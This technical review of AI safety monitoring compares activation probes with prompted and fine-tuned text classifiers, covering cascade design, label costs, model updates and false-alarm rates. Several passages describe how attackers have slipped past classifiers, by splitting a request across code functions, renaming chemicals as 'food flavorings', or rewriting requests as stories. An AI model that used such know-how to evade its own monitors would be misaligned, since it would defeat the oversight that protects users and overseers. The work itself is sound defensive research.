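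Checking the prompt and the response separately also left gaps. Attackers could scatter a question across the functions of a computer program and have the model reassemble it, so that the prompt looked harmless. They could also tell the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* closes these gaps with an "exchange classifier", which judges the response together with the prompt. It was harder to get past, but it used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

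The researchers then reduced the cost in two steps. First, they put a small classifier in front of a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier cost a third as much to run and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. By the cost formula, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's cost, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that total. When a cascade defers few cases, most of its cost is in the first stage, so they then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run.

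The probe takes activations from all layers of the monitored model and produces a score at every token. Training it was awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this by weighting each token's loss by the probe's current harmfulness score for that token. Low-scoring tokens then hardly count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a single high score counts heavily, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms.

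In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The mixture helps because the probe and Haiku rank exchanges differently. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe's ranking differed more from Haiku's than the small classifier's did, and combining the probe with Haiku reduced successful attacks more than combining the two classifiers.

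| System | Added computation (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then Haiku | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation and an eighth of the earlier cascade's. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. These results are the strongest evidence for a cascade in practice, because the 5.5% figure and the refusal rate come from a month of real traffic.

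The other two columns support more modest claims. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the researchers measured their own implementation of the first version, its rate was 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Testers also found too few weaknesses to rank the last three systems. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The probe therefore greatly reduced the system's compute without making it noticeably easier to break, but it is still unclear whether the probe made the system more robust.

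Anthropic's second stage was a fine-tuned classifier, so its results support cascades but not specifically those with a prompted second stage. A developer with no labelled data for the second stage would have to rely on a prompted model, as in the Gemini study.

### When the probe is the better judge

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the usual assumption behind a cascade, that the stage that uses more compute is more accurate, is only partly true. The team, at Reflection AI, trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a language model the company makes, to detect cyber misuse by users of AI agents. The probe updates a running summary of the session with each token. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each covering a single request, action or explanation.

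With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while prompted Kimi K3, a leading open model, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, against Kimi's 7.2%. Over whole sessions, the two were almost equal, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful ones and Kimi 92.6% at similar false-positive rates. The probe was therefore mainly better at finding the harmful part of a session, which matters if the software has to stop an agent at the right moment.

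Kimi raised fewer false alarms, flagging 0.03% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions compared with the probe's 0.56%. Prompted models were also better at separating isolated harmful requests from harmless ones when false alarms had to be rare. Alfano and colleagues didn't test a cascade, but their results suggest that a prompted model could review the probe's flags before anyone suspends an account. Letting it overrule the probe on each step of a long session, however, might discard correct flags.

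In their measurements, a probe this active also reduced output by 4.8% when it shared the processors that served Beam to 64 users at once. Running the probe on its own processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

### A second probe to help the model

Probes can also be useful after the first stage. One proposal is to train a separate probe for the deferred cases and show its scores to the model that reviews them. A first-stage probe should use little compute and miss very few cases, while the second probe should give the reviewer information that it can't get from the text. For example, the second probe could score each sentence of a response for signs of lying. It should be judged more by how much its scores help the reviewer than by its accuracy on its own.

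The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. A conversation reaches the reviewer because a probe gave it a high score, and a second probe on similar activations will often score it high too. The reviewer might treat the second score as independent confirmation, or rely on the scores so heavily that it stops judging the text. One remedy is to report only how far each sentence's score is from the conversation's average. If four sentences score 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, their average is 0.4, which the first stage has in effect already used. The new information is that the third sentence is 0.5 above the average.

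It isn't clear how often this would help. After a competition on detecting lies by language models, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that a small model that read only the text detected most forms of deception by much larger models. The small model, which could use its own knowledge and the context of the whole exchange, did better than EleutherAI had expected. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario, but outside their training data they could respond to signals unrelated to the conversation. Giving such scores to a reviewer could make it less accurate.

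### Cases that the model never sees

A conversation that the probe clears never reaches the model, so if the probe clears 10% of attacks, the cascade catches at most 90%, however good the model is. A mean linear probe could have kept nearly all the long attacks from reaching Gemini Flash, which would have caught 94% of them.

Attackers don't have to fool the stronger monitor if they can find wording that reliably gets a low score from the weaker one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small drop in the first stage's quality on ordinary data could give an attacker a significant advantage, and note that their tests included no attacks aimed at the probes. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. In the Gemini tests, however, rewriting requests as stories got 42% of them past the selected probe and 21% past Flash. But the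 two companies' probes differ, and a cascade would have sent the second monitor some of the stories that the probe alone would have cleared.

The simplest protection against clearing harmful conversations is to lower the clearing threshold, but this defers more conversations to the model. Raising the deferral rate from 8% to 16% doubles the number of questions and the cost of asking them. A developer can also send the model a random sample of cleared conversations, but this finds few harmful ones when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and the probe clears 50 of those. A random 1% of the cleared conversations would contain an average of 0.5 harmful ones. If the conversations are still in the cache, the developer may be able to afford to ask the model about all of them after the response, leaving the cascade to handle only the decisions that can't wait.

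## How much labelled data a probe needs to beat asking

A probe trained on very few labelled examples usually does worse than simply asking the model, but with enough examples it can do better. The number needed depends on what the probe is meant to detect, how well the model answers the question without training, and how closely the examples resemble real conversations. Labels also cost money, and a developer may have to pay for some of them again when the model changes.

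### The comparison on GPT-4o

The most direct comparison is by Tillman and Mossing, who in April 2025 tested both methods on the same snapshot of GPT-4o and the same passages. Two of their four tasks were to detect harassment and to detect violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled. The passages included conversations and plain text, and some were not in English. The third task was to tell GPT-4o's correct answers from its wrong ones on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI selected because they are hard for GPT-4o. The fourth was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

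The researchers used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The basic probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations in the original chat. For prompted probing, they used a template with the question after the passage. Also naming the category before the passage helped only slightly. They trained each probe on increasing numbers of examples and compared its AUROC with that of asking, which stays constant because asking uses no labels.

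| Task | Test cases, positive and negative | Positive examples available for training |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 149 and 373 | about 600 |
| Violence | 222 and 300 | about 890 |
| Correct SimpleQA answers | 1,013 and 1,017 | about 4,000 |
| Favourable film reviews | 871 and 835 | about 3,500 |

Prompted probing needed the fewest labels, so it was generally the first to overtake asking. With more data, basic probes and probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could overtake it too. Tillman and Mossing plot the points where probes overtake asking but don't list the values. The last column of the table gives an upper limit: any probe that beat asking on harassment needed at most about 600 positive and 600 negative examples. On SimpleQA, every kind of probe was substantially better than asking.

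The crossing points, where a probe starts to beat asking, are less exact than they look on a plotted curve. With 149 positive and 373 negative test cases, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.013. Scoring both methods on the same passages makes the measured difference between them somewhat more reliable. But if doubling the training set adds only 0.01 to a probe's AUROC, an error of 0.01 in that difference moves the crossing point by a factor of two.

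### Why probes did best on wrong answers

When GPT-4o judges its own answer, it relies on much the same information that produced the answer. If it learned the wrong year for a scientist's prize, such as 1998, it will probably answer 1998 and then confirm it. A probe is trained with extra information, because its labels come from an answer key.

The way the researchers built the dataset probably widened the gap. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, where asking again might have revealed a guess. It also gave every answer to a question the same label, so a probe can score well by recognising the kinds of question that GPT-4o gets wrong, without detecting anything false in a particular answer. No question appeared in both training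 and test data, so the probe can't have memorised the test questions, but it could have learned that GPT-4o usually gets questions about, say, minor local officials wrong.

This would still help a developer who wants to warn users about unreliable answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model "knows" an answer is false and fails to say so.

### Asking first, then reading the activations

Prompted probing starts with the same forward pass as asking, over a copy of the conversation followed by the question. The developer then ignores the answer and applies a probe, trained on activations from the same template, to the last token's activations.

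Asking the model is close to using a probe. The score from asking is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, which, apart from a rescaling step, is a weighted sum of the last token's final activations. The model learned those weights in its general training. Prompted probing instead uses weights fitted to the developer's labels and applies them at an earlier layer.

For example, suppose that after the question a violent story has the activations (2, 1.5), and a refusal to write one has (2.2, −1). If the answer depends only on the first number, the refusal scores higher, 2.2 against 2. A probe with the weights (0.5, 1) gives the story 2.5 and the refusal 0.1. Both methods use the same activations, but the model's own weights don't separate the story from the refusal the way the developer wants.

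Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage into the last token. This would make the distinction easier for the probe to learn, which would explain why it needs fewer labels. It would also explain why adding the model's answer didn't help. They trained a second classifier on both the probe's score and the "Yes" minus "No" difference, and it did about as well as the better of the two alone. The activations that lead to the answer probably already contain most of what the answer could add.

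Later work supports the method but casts some doubt on the explanation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested a series of suffixes that each added one ingredient. A classification suffix raised the AUROC in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations, by up to about 0.04. The gain came from the question's format, not from naming the thing to detect. Probes that pool many tokens also improved, although the best suffix varied by probe type. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) found no consistent pattern in probe performance across prompts, and could not conclude that a relevant prompt improves the activations. So a developer should test different suffixes rather than assume that a more precise description of the harm will give a better probe.

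If each doubling of the training set adds 0.01, the suffix's gain of 0.04 equals the gain from four doublings, which would require 16 times as many labels.

### SAE features, examples in the prompt and unlabelled data

SAE probes were about as accurate as prompted probing when data was plentiful, and they didn't need the extra question. The researchers took each SAE feature's highest value in the passage, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. For harassment, as few as ten features gave competitive results with all the training data.

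Taking the maximum across tokens works for SAE features because each one tends to respond to a single thing. It made the probe worse on raw activations, each of which mixes many unrelated things. It also did badly on film reviews when there were few examples, probably because the last token already sums up the reviewer's opinion and the other tokens mostly add noise. An SAE probe on only the last token removed that disadvantage. Combining SAE features with a monitoring question brought no substantial further gain.

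Training the SAE takes the most resources. OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens before fine-tuning, equivalent to 68 million conversations of 2,000 tokens each. A developer can use one SAE for many probes, but if they need only one probe, the prompted method takes far fewer resources to set up.

Labelled examples can also go into the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Tillman and Mossing added 1 to 32 examples, each with its correct answer, and saw no benefit. For harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse. The model may have handled the long prompts badly, since the passages were often hundreds of tokens long and 32 of them could add some 10,000 tokens to each check. Better-chosen examples might have helped. But in McKenzie and colleagues' test on high-stakes conversations, 32 examples from the target data improved a probe, so a small set of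 labels may be more useful for training a probe than for prompting.

The researchers also tried to find a direction in the activations using almost no labels. They asked the question about every training passage, subtracted the resulting activations in pairs, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "yes". The method never beat asking, even though it requires the same question.

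### Training in one language and testing in others

Tillman and Mossing tested how well the probes transfer from English passages to other languages, and between single passages and conversations. They ran both tests on two kinds of harm, which gave four cases. Among probes that did equally well on the kind of data they were trained on, prompted probes did at least as well as basic probes on the new kind in all four cases, while SAE probes did worse than basic probes in two.

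A developer with only English labels would therefore do better with prompted probing than with SAE features. Asking the model avoids the problem of narrow training data, although it may still judge some languages less accurately than others.

### Testing the recommendations against the caveats

Tillman and Mossing recommend asking as a strong starting point for anyone with enough compute. If labels are plentiful, they recommend prompted probing, or SAE probing for a developer who can train an SAE but doesn't have the compute to ask the question. For a developer who can do neither, they suggest a basic probe and as many labels as possible.

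Most of their caveats suggest that asking could do better than it did in their tests. They put little effort into wording the question, and other researchers have since turned a nearly useless monitor into an excellent one by changing its prompt. They also didn't let the model reason before answering, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. With a better prompt, a probe would need more labelled data to beat asking in every case, perhaps more than is available.

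The third caveat, which counts against both methods, is that a developer with thousands of labels could also fine-tune a separate text monitor. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best results on harassment and violence, though it was trained on a different, larger dataset. A probe's main advantage over such a model is its low running cost.

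Later comparisons also used hastily written questions. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes beat larger prompted models at recognising harmful requests, but its prompt was not carefully optimised and the prompted models had no training on that kind of data. In *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered one fixed question per task. The paper's own monitor is similar to prompted probing but needs less compute. It uses a small extra layer that many models have for predicting upcoming tokens to speed up generation, and which keeps its own cache. The monitor feeds this layer a learned vector in place of a written question, then applies a linear probe to the layer's output. The table gives the monitor's accuracy on Qwen3.5-27B with a single learned vector.

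| Task | Training examples | Learned vector and probe | Asking GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the system prompt | 5,000 | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning repeats itself | about 4,950 | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | about 4,960 | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| Unsafe prompt, in many languages | 10,000 | 76.2% | 78.1% |

The probe beats asking by the most on the two tasks about reasoning, where GPT-5.4 labelled the data following a detailed rubric. What counts as "repeating" or "exploring" is partly a matter of convention, which a probe can learn from thousands of labels. On unsafe prompts, which any general model can recognise to some extent, 10,000 labels gave the probe no advantage. Five learned vectors brought the probe level with asking, at 78.2%.

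### From 80 examples to 25,000

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) notes that a few hundred examples have been enough in recent research on probes. Two studies from October 2026 measured how many examples probes need and got very different numbers.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four models that wrote the synthetic data from prompts describing the test sets. The last column is for probes trained on real examples from the test sets.

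| Target | 80 synthetic examples | 590 synthetic examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Following instructions | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A probe needs more labelled data to detect failures to follow instructions than to detect high-stakes situations, because examples of one kind of failure do little to help it detect others. For example, an unjustified refusal looks quite different from an answer based on the wrong document. Examples of one kind of high-stakes situation are enough for the probe to detect nearly all the others.

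A developer can estimate the extra need before collecting any real data, by training a probe on one kind of example and testing it on the others. If there are K kinds and the average AUROC on the others is T, Checkervarty estimates that the mixed set must be larger than a set of only the right kind by a factor of

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The estimated factor is 1.1 for high-stakes situations (K = 4, T = 0.98) and 3 for instruction-following (K = 6, T = 0.80), where the measured factor was about 5. The estimate is rough, but it shows which targets will need more labelled data.

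Checkervarty didn't compare the probes with asking a model. In an earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues, prompted Gemma-3-27B had an AUROC of 0.945 on six high-stakes test sets, four of which Checkervarty reused. The probe trained on synthetic examples reached 0.93, which is probably no better, and increasing the number of examples from 80 to 590 barely helped. Training on real examples raised the probe's AUROC to 0.98. For this target, the source of the data seems to matter more than the amount.

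Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used much harder data, made up of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a request for a printer that makes convincing banknotes and the same request about "stage money". They trained probes on 20 models, using 32 to a million labels, and measured error as 1 minus the AUROC.

With unlimited labels, the error reaches a floor that depends on the size of the model. For probes that use all layers of a Qwen2.5 model to judge whether statements are true, the floor is about 0.15 × N^(−0.22), where N is the number of parameters in billions. With D labels, the error is

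floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N),

where B is 3,400. With no labels the error is 0.5, which is guessing, and as D grows the second term shrinks to nothing. If asking has an error of e, we can solve for the number of labels at which the probe draws level:

D = (B / √N) × (0.5 − e) / (e − floor).

For a 32-billion-parameter model the floor is 0.07, which gives the following results.

| AUROC of asking | Labels the probe needs to match it |
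|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,400 |
| 0.85 | 2,600 |
| 0.90 | 8,000 |
| 0.92 | 25,000 |
| 0.94 | no number is enough |

The lower rows are very rough, because the formula misses the measured errors by about 0.03 on average, and near the error floor a small miss greatly changes the estimated number of labels. The general pattern is more reliable. A probe can overtake a mediocre prompt with a modest number of labels, but each further improvement in the prompt adds more to the number needed than the last. If the prompt is good enough, this kind of probe never overtakes it, however many labels it has.

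The constants also vary between models and tasks. B was only 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 family, so a model of the same size would need about an eighth as many labels to get equally close to its floor. Simpler probes also need fewer labels, but they do worse when labels are plentiful. On Qwen2.5-32B, a last-token probe beat the all-layer probe with up to about 9,100 labels and did worse with more.

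### Finding and paying for examples

Synthetic examples are cheap to generate. The 8,000 messages that McKenzie and colleagues used came to about 800,000 tokens, which would cost $8 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's output price. Paying people to design the prompts, look for words that give away the label and check the labels costs far more.

Real examples of harm are expensive to collect because they are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, someone has to read about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones. At $2 per label, that would cost $200,000. A developer can reduce the cost by asking a model about the conversations first and having people check only the ones it flags. The probe's training set will then contain few of the harmful conversations that the model misses, so the probe may miss similar ones too.

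When harmful examples are very scarce, it helps to train on all the harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 harmful examples, adding hundreds of harmless ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with a balanced set. With 50 or more harmful examples, the advantage almost disappeared. For spam, adding one harmful example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding 10 or 20 for each real one made the probes worse.

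These results don't show that a few examples are enough to beat asking. For the spam task, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only messages that the model had classified correctly when asked, so asking would have had a perfect score on the same data.

### When the developer updates the model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for only 1.9% of the probes. Light fine-tuning with a small set of added weights did so for 43%. Probes for personal data degraded most, and those related to refusals degraded least.

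The new activations usually still contained the information, in a slightly different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a transformation that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half of its lost performance or reached an AUROC above 0.70. Checking that the repair worked still requires labelled test data for each case.

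Switching to an entirely new model normally means training a new probe. Whether the new probe needs new labels depends on what it detects, though Wu and Wei say that new labels are required. Whether a user's request is harmful doesn't depend on the model that receives it, so the developer can run the old labelled requests through the new model and train on the new activations. A probe that detects the model's errors or harmful replies does need new labels, because the new model will make different errors and give different replies.

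A prompt is easier than a probe to move to another model, since it works on any model that can process it. The developer still has to test it again but doesn't have to train anything.

### Carrying a probe to a different model

In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos of Qualcomm tried to avoid retraining altogether in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Two models may represent the same text with vectors of different lengths, and even vectors of equal length can use different coordinates. The researchers therefore describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors.

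Each model first processes the anchors. For a new text, software joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and measures its angle to each anchor's vector. These angles are the probe's only input. Suppose one model represents a text as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles are 45° and 90°. If a second model has the same vectors rotated by 90°, the text becomes (0, 1) and the anchors become (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles are still 45° and 90°. A probe trained on the first model's angles would therefore work on the second without new labels.

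Real models don't match this neatly. The safety task was to predict whether a text monitor, Llama Guard 3, would classify the model's response as unsafe. The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Angle probe, same model | Angle probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

The transferred probes kept about 85% of the angle probes' advantage over guessing. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases a probe caught at a 10% false-positive rate. On model families outside the original group, the AUROC on BeaverTails ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. Those newer models gave unsafe responses to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, or 2 to 10 in a test set of 200, so the figures are very uncertain.

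Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution would be correct did little better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the model's activations contained the information, but in an arrangement incompatible with the transferred probes. The unlabelled anchors showed no sign of this problem. A transferred probe could be useful in the first days after a model change, but the developer needs labelled examples from the new model before relying on it.

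### A break-even calculation

A basic probe adds almost nothing to the cost of each conversation, so the saving is roughly the whole cost of asking. If the developer needs L labels at a price p each, spends F on training and engineering, and saves s per conversation, the probe pays for itself after

(L × p + F) / s

conversations. Suppose 2,000 labels cost $2 each and the engineering costs $16,000, for a total of $20,000. With the earlier prices for a question about a 20,000-token conversation, the results are as follows.

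| What the probe replaces | Saving per conversation | Conversations to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, conversation in the cache | $0.005 | 4 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no cache | $0.040 | 500,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no cache | $0.161 | 124,000 |

The setup costs are assumed and leave out the labels for testing, which both methods need. A large provider would reach even the highest of these figures quickly, while a small company with a cached conversation might never do so.

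Model changes add a recurring cost. If retraining and retesting the probe cost $6,000 every three months, a developer who could have used the cache needs about 13,000 conversations a day to recover that money. Without the cache, a developer replacing Fable needs about 400 a day.

Prompted probing never breaks even in this sense, because it requires labels in addition to the same question as asking. The only reason to use it is better accuracy.

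Errors can easily outweigh these savings. If the probe wrongly flags one more conversation in 1,000 than the prompted model does, and each flag takes $5 of a person's time, the extra cost is $0.005 per conversation, which cancels the entire saving over a cached question.

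## Which monitor holds up when false alarms must be rare

Most conversations with a language model are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the harmful conversations but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The table shows the results for other false-positive rates if the monitor still catches 90.

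| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The upper rows may be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade, but a monitor that blocks users on its own needs to be near the bottom. A stricter threshold also makes a monitor miss more harmful conversations, and how many more varies greatly between monitors.

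### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC summarizes performance at every threshold, including those with false-positive rates of 30% or 60%, which few developers would use. Two invented monitors, A and B, both have an AUROC of 0.95. With monitor A, every harmful conversation scores higher than exactly 95% of the harmless ones. With monitor B, 90% of the harmful conversations score higher than all the harmless ones and the other 10% score higher than half of them, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1%, monitor A catches none of the harmful conversations, while monitor B catches 90% of them.

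Real detectors can behave like monitor A. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals on twelve kinds of jailbreak. One detector compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for one kind of jailbreak, but caught only 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. The attack prompts all contained the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end, so they probably had similar scores, which would explain why a small change in the threshold caught the rest.

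Tehabsim and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on each of four older open models. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across the models. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probes caught only 19% to 42% of attacks on average, and none of the other three detectors exceeded 42%.

### Four probes against two specialised text monitors

Guan and colleagues at Peking University compared probes with text monitors on responses from Qwen2.5-32B. They trained four probes and a text monitor based on Qwen2.5-7B on the same 20,000 labelled responses, half of them harmful. They used a second text monitor, Qwen3Guard, as released. The test responses came from two jailbreaks, one of which tells the model not to refuse in its usual way. The researchers set each threshold on 89 responses, 51 of them harmless, and tested it on 346 harmful and 483 harmless ones.

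In the table, each pair of figures gives the share of harmful responses caught and the share of harmless ones flagged.

| Monitor | AUROC | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% and 3.9% | 98.6% and 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% and 2.5% | 95.4% and 10.4% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 0.971 | 92.8% and 6.8% | 96.2% and 12.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% and 3.9% | 96.8% and 14.5% |
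| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% and 0.2% | 98.3% and 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% and 2.1% | 96.8% and 5.6% |

The best probe's AUROC is only 0.014 below Qwen3Guard's. But with thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, the probe flagged 19% of the harmless responses and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%. Both rates could be much lower on ordinary traffic, because every harmless response in this test was a reply to a jailbreak.

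Better thresholds would not have closed the whole gap between the text monitors and the probes. The fine-tuned text monitor caught 98.3% of harmful responses at an actual false-positive rate of 6.2%, while the rolling-mean probe caught 92.8% at a similar rate of 6.8%. The text monitors therefore separated harmful from harmless responses better, in addition to staying closer to the target false-positive rate.

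The small calibration set adds a lot of uncertainty. It had 51 harmless responses, so a single false alarm was a rate of 2%, and the researchers couldn't measure a 1% rate. The fine-tuned monitor's 0.2% on the test set is also a single false alarm. But bad luck doesn't easily explain the mean probe's 19%. If 19% of harmless responses score above a threshold, the chance that at most two of 51 independent responses do is about 0.2%. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, however, so the calibration set may have been less informative than 51 independent responses.

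### False alarms during generation

The probes did better when the monitors had to check a response as the model wrote it. Guan and colleagues checked each response every 32 characters and counted a harmless response as a false alarm if any check exceeded the threshold. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check would flag 40% of harmless cases after 10 independent checks and 64% after 20. To account for this buildup of false alarms, Guan and colleagues set the threshold using the highest score of each harmless calibration response.

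| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Typical position of the first flag | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The rolling-mean probe had the fewest false alarms, with 3 on 172 harmless responses compared with 10 for Qwen3Guard, though the difference could be partly chance. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful responses and flagged them earliest, but the study didn't record where the harmful content began, so an earlier flag isn't necessarily better. The fine-tuned monitor was nearly perfect on complete responses but did badly in this test, probably because it had trained only on complete ones.

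Both text monitors had been trained for the task. One had learned from the same labels as the probes, and Qwen3Guard's developers had trained it to detect unsafe content. The results show that probes can do worse than trained text monitors, but not how probes compare with asking Qwen2.5-32B zero-shot about its own responses. That model is eight times as large as Qwen3Guard but has no special training for the task, so it could be more or less accurate than the probes.

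Other tests of prompted models gave conflicting results. At a false-positive rate of 1%, prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught more high-stakes conversations than McKenzie and colleagues' probe. But *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that a probe was better at catching malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 68.2% of them, while a zero-shot Llama judge caught 46.0%.

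### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A developer can work out how many harmless examples are enough to support a threshold. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m harmless cases. If a share α of all harmless cases scores above some level, the chance that a random sample of m contains none of them is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is no higher than α, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

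m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

Gao uses this rule for limits of 5% and 10%. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By this standard, the 51 harmless responses in the Peking University study were too few for even a 5% limit on false alarms. The test during generation used only 28, one fewer than a 10% limit requires.

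The requirement applies to both probes and prompted models, and it may be easier to meet than it looks. In a service where 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a random sample of 2,995 contains 0.3 harmful ones on average. Someone has to check only the highest-scoring conversations in the sample to make sure a harmful one hasn't raised the threshold. Getting independent conversations is harder, because 3,000 from one customer may closely resemble each other.

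A large enough sample of harmless cases limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything. The limit also holds only if new harmless cases come from the same mix as the sample.

### Whether activations add anything to the text

Gao applied the rule to four tasks and compared three monitors on each. One read only the text, one used activations, and one combined the two. The table shows the share of target cases each monitor caught when thresholds were set to allow at most 5% false alarms.

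| Target | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Requests that the model will refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool's output | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Agent fails a task in a web browser | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped with the first two targets, high-stakes messages and refusals. The evidence is weaker for high-stakes messages, because the text monitor there used only the words in the message and no language model. For refusals, the text monitor also used three predictions from a prompted 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and adding activations still raised the share of refusals caught by about 11 percentage points. On requests that didn't appear in the training data, the gain was about 8 points.

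The gain shows only that some of the information in the text was easier for a simple probe to use than for the text monitor. It doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the text. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently capable reader with the same text could in principle work out anything a probe can.

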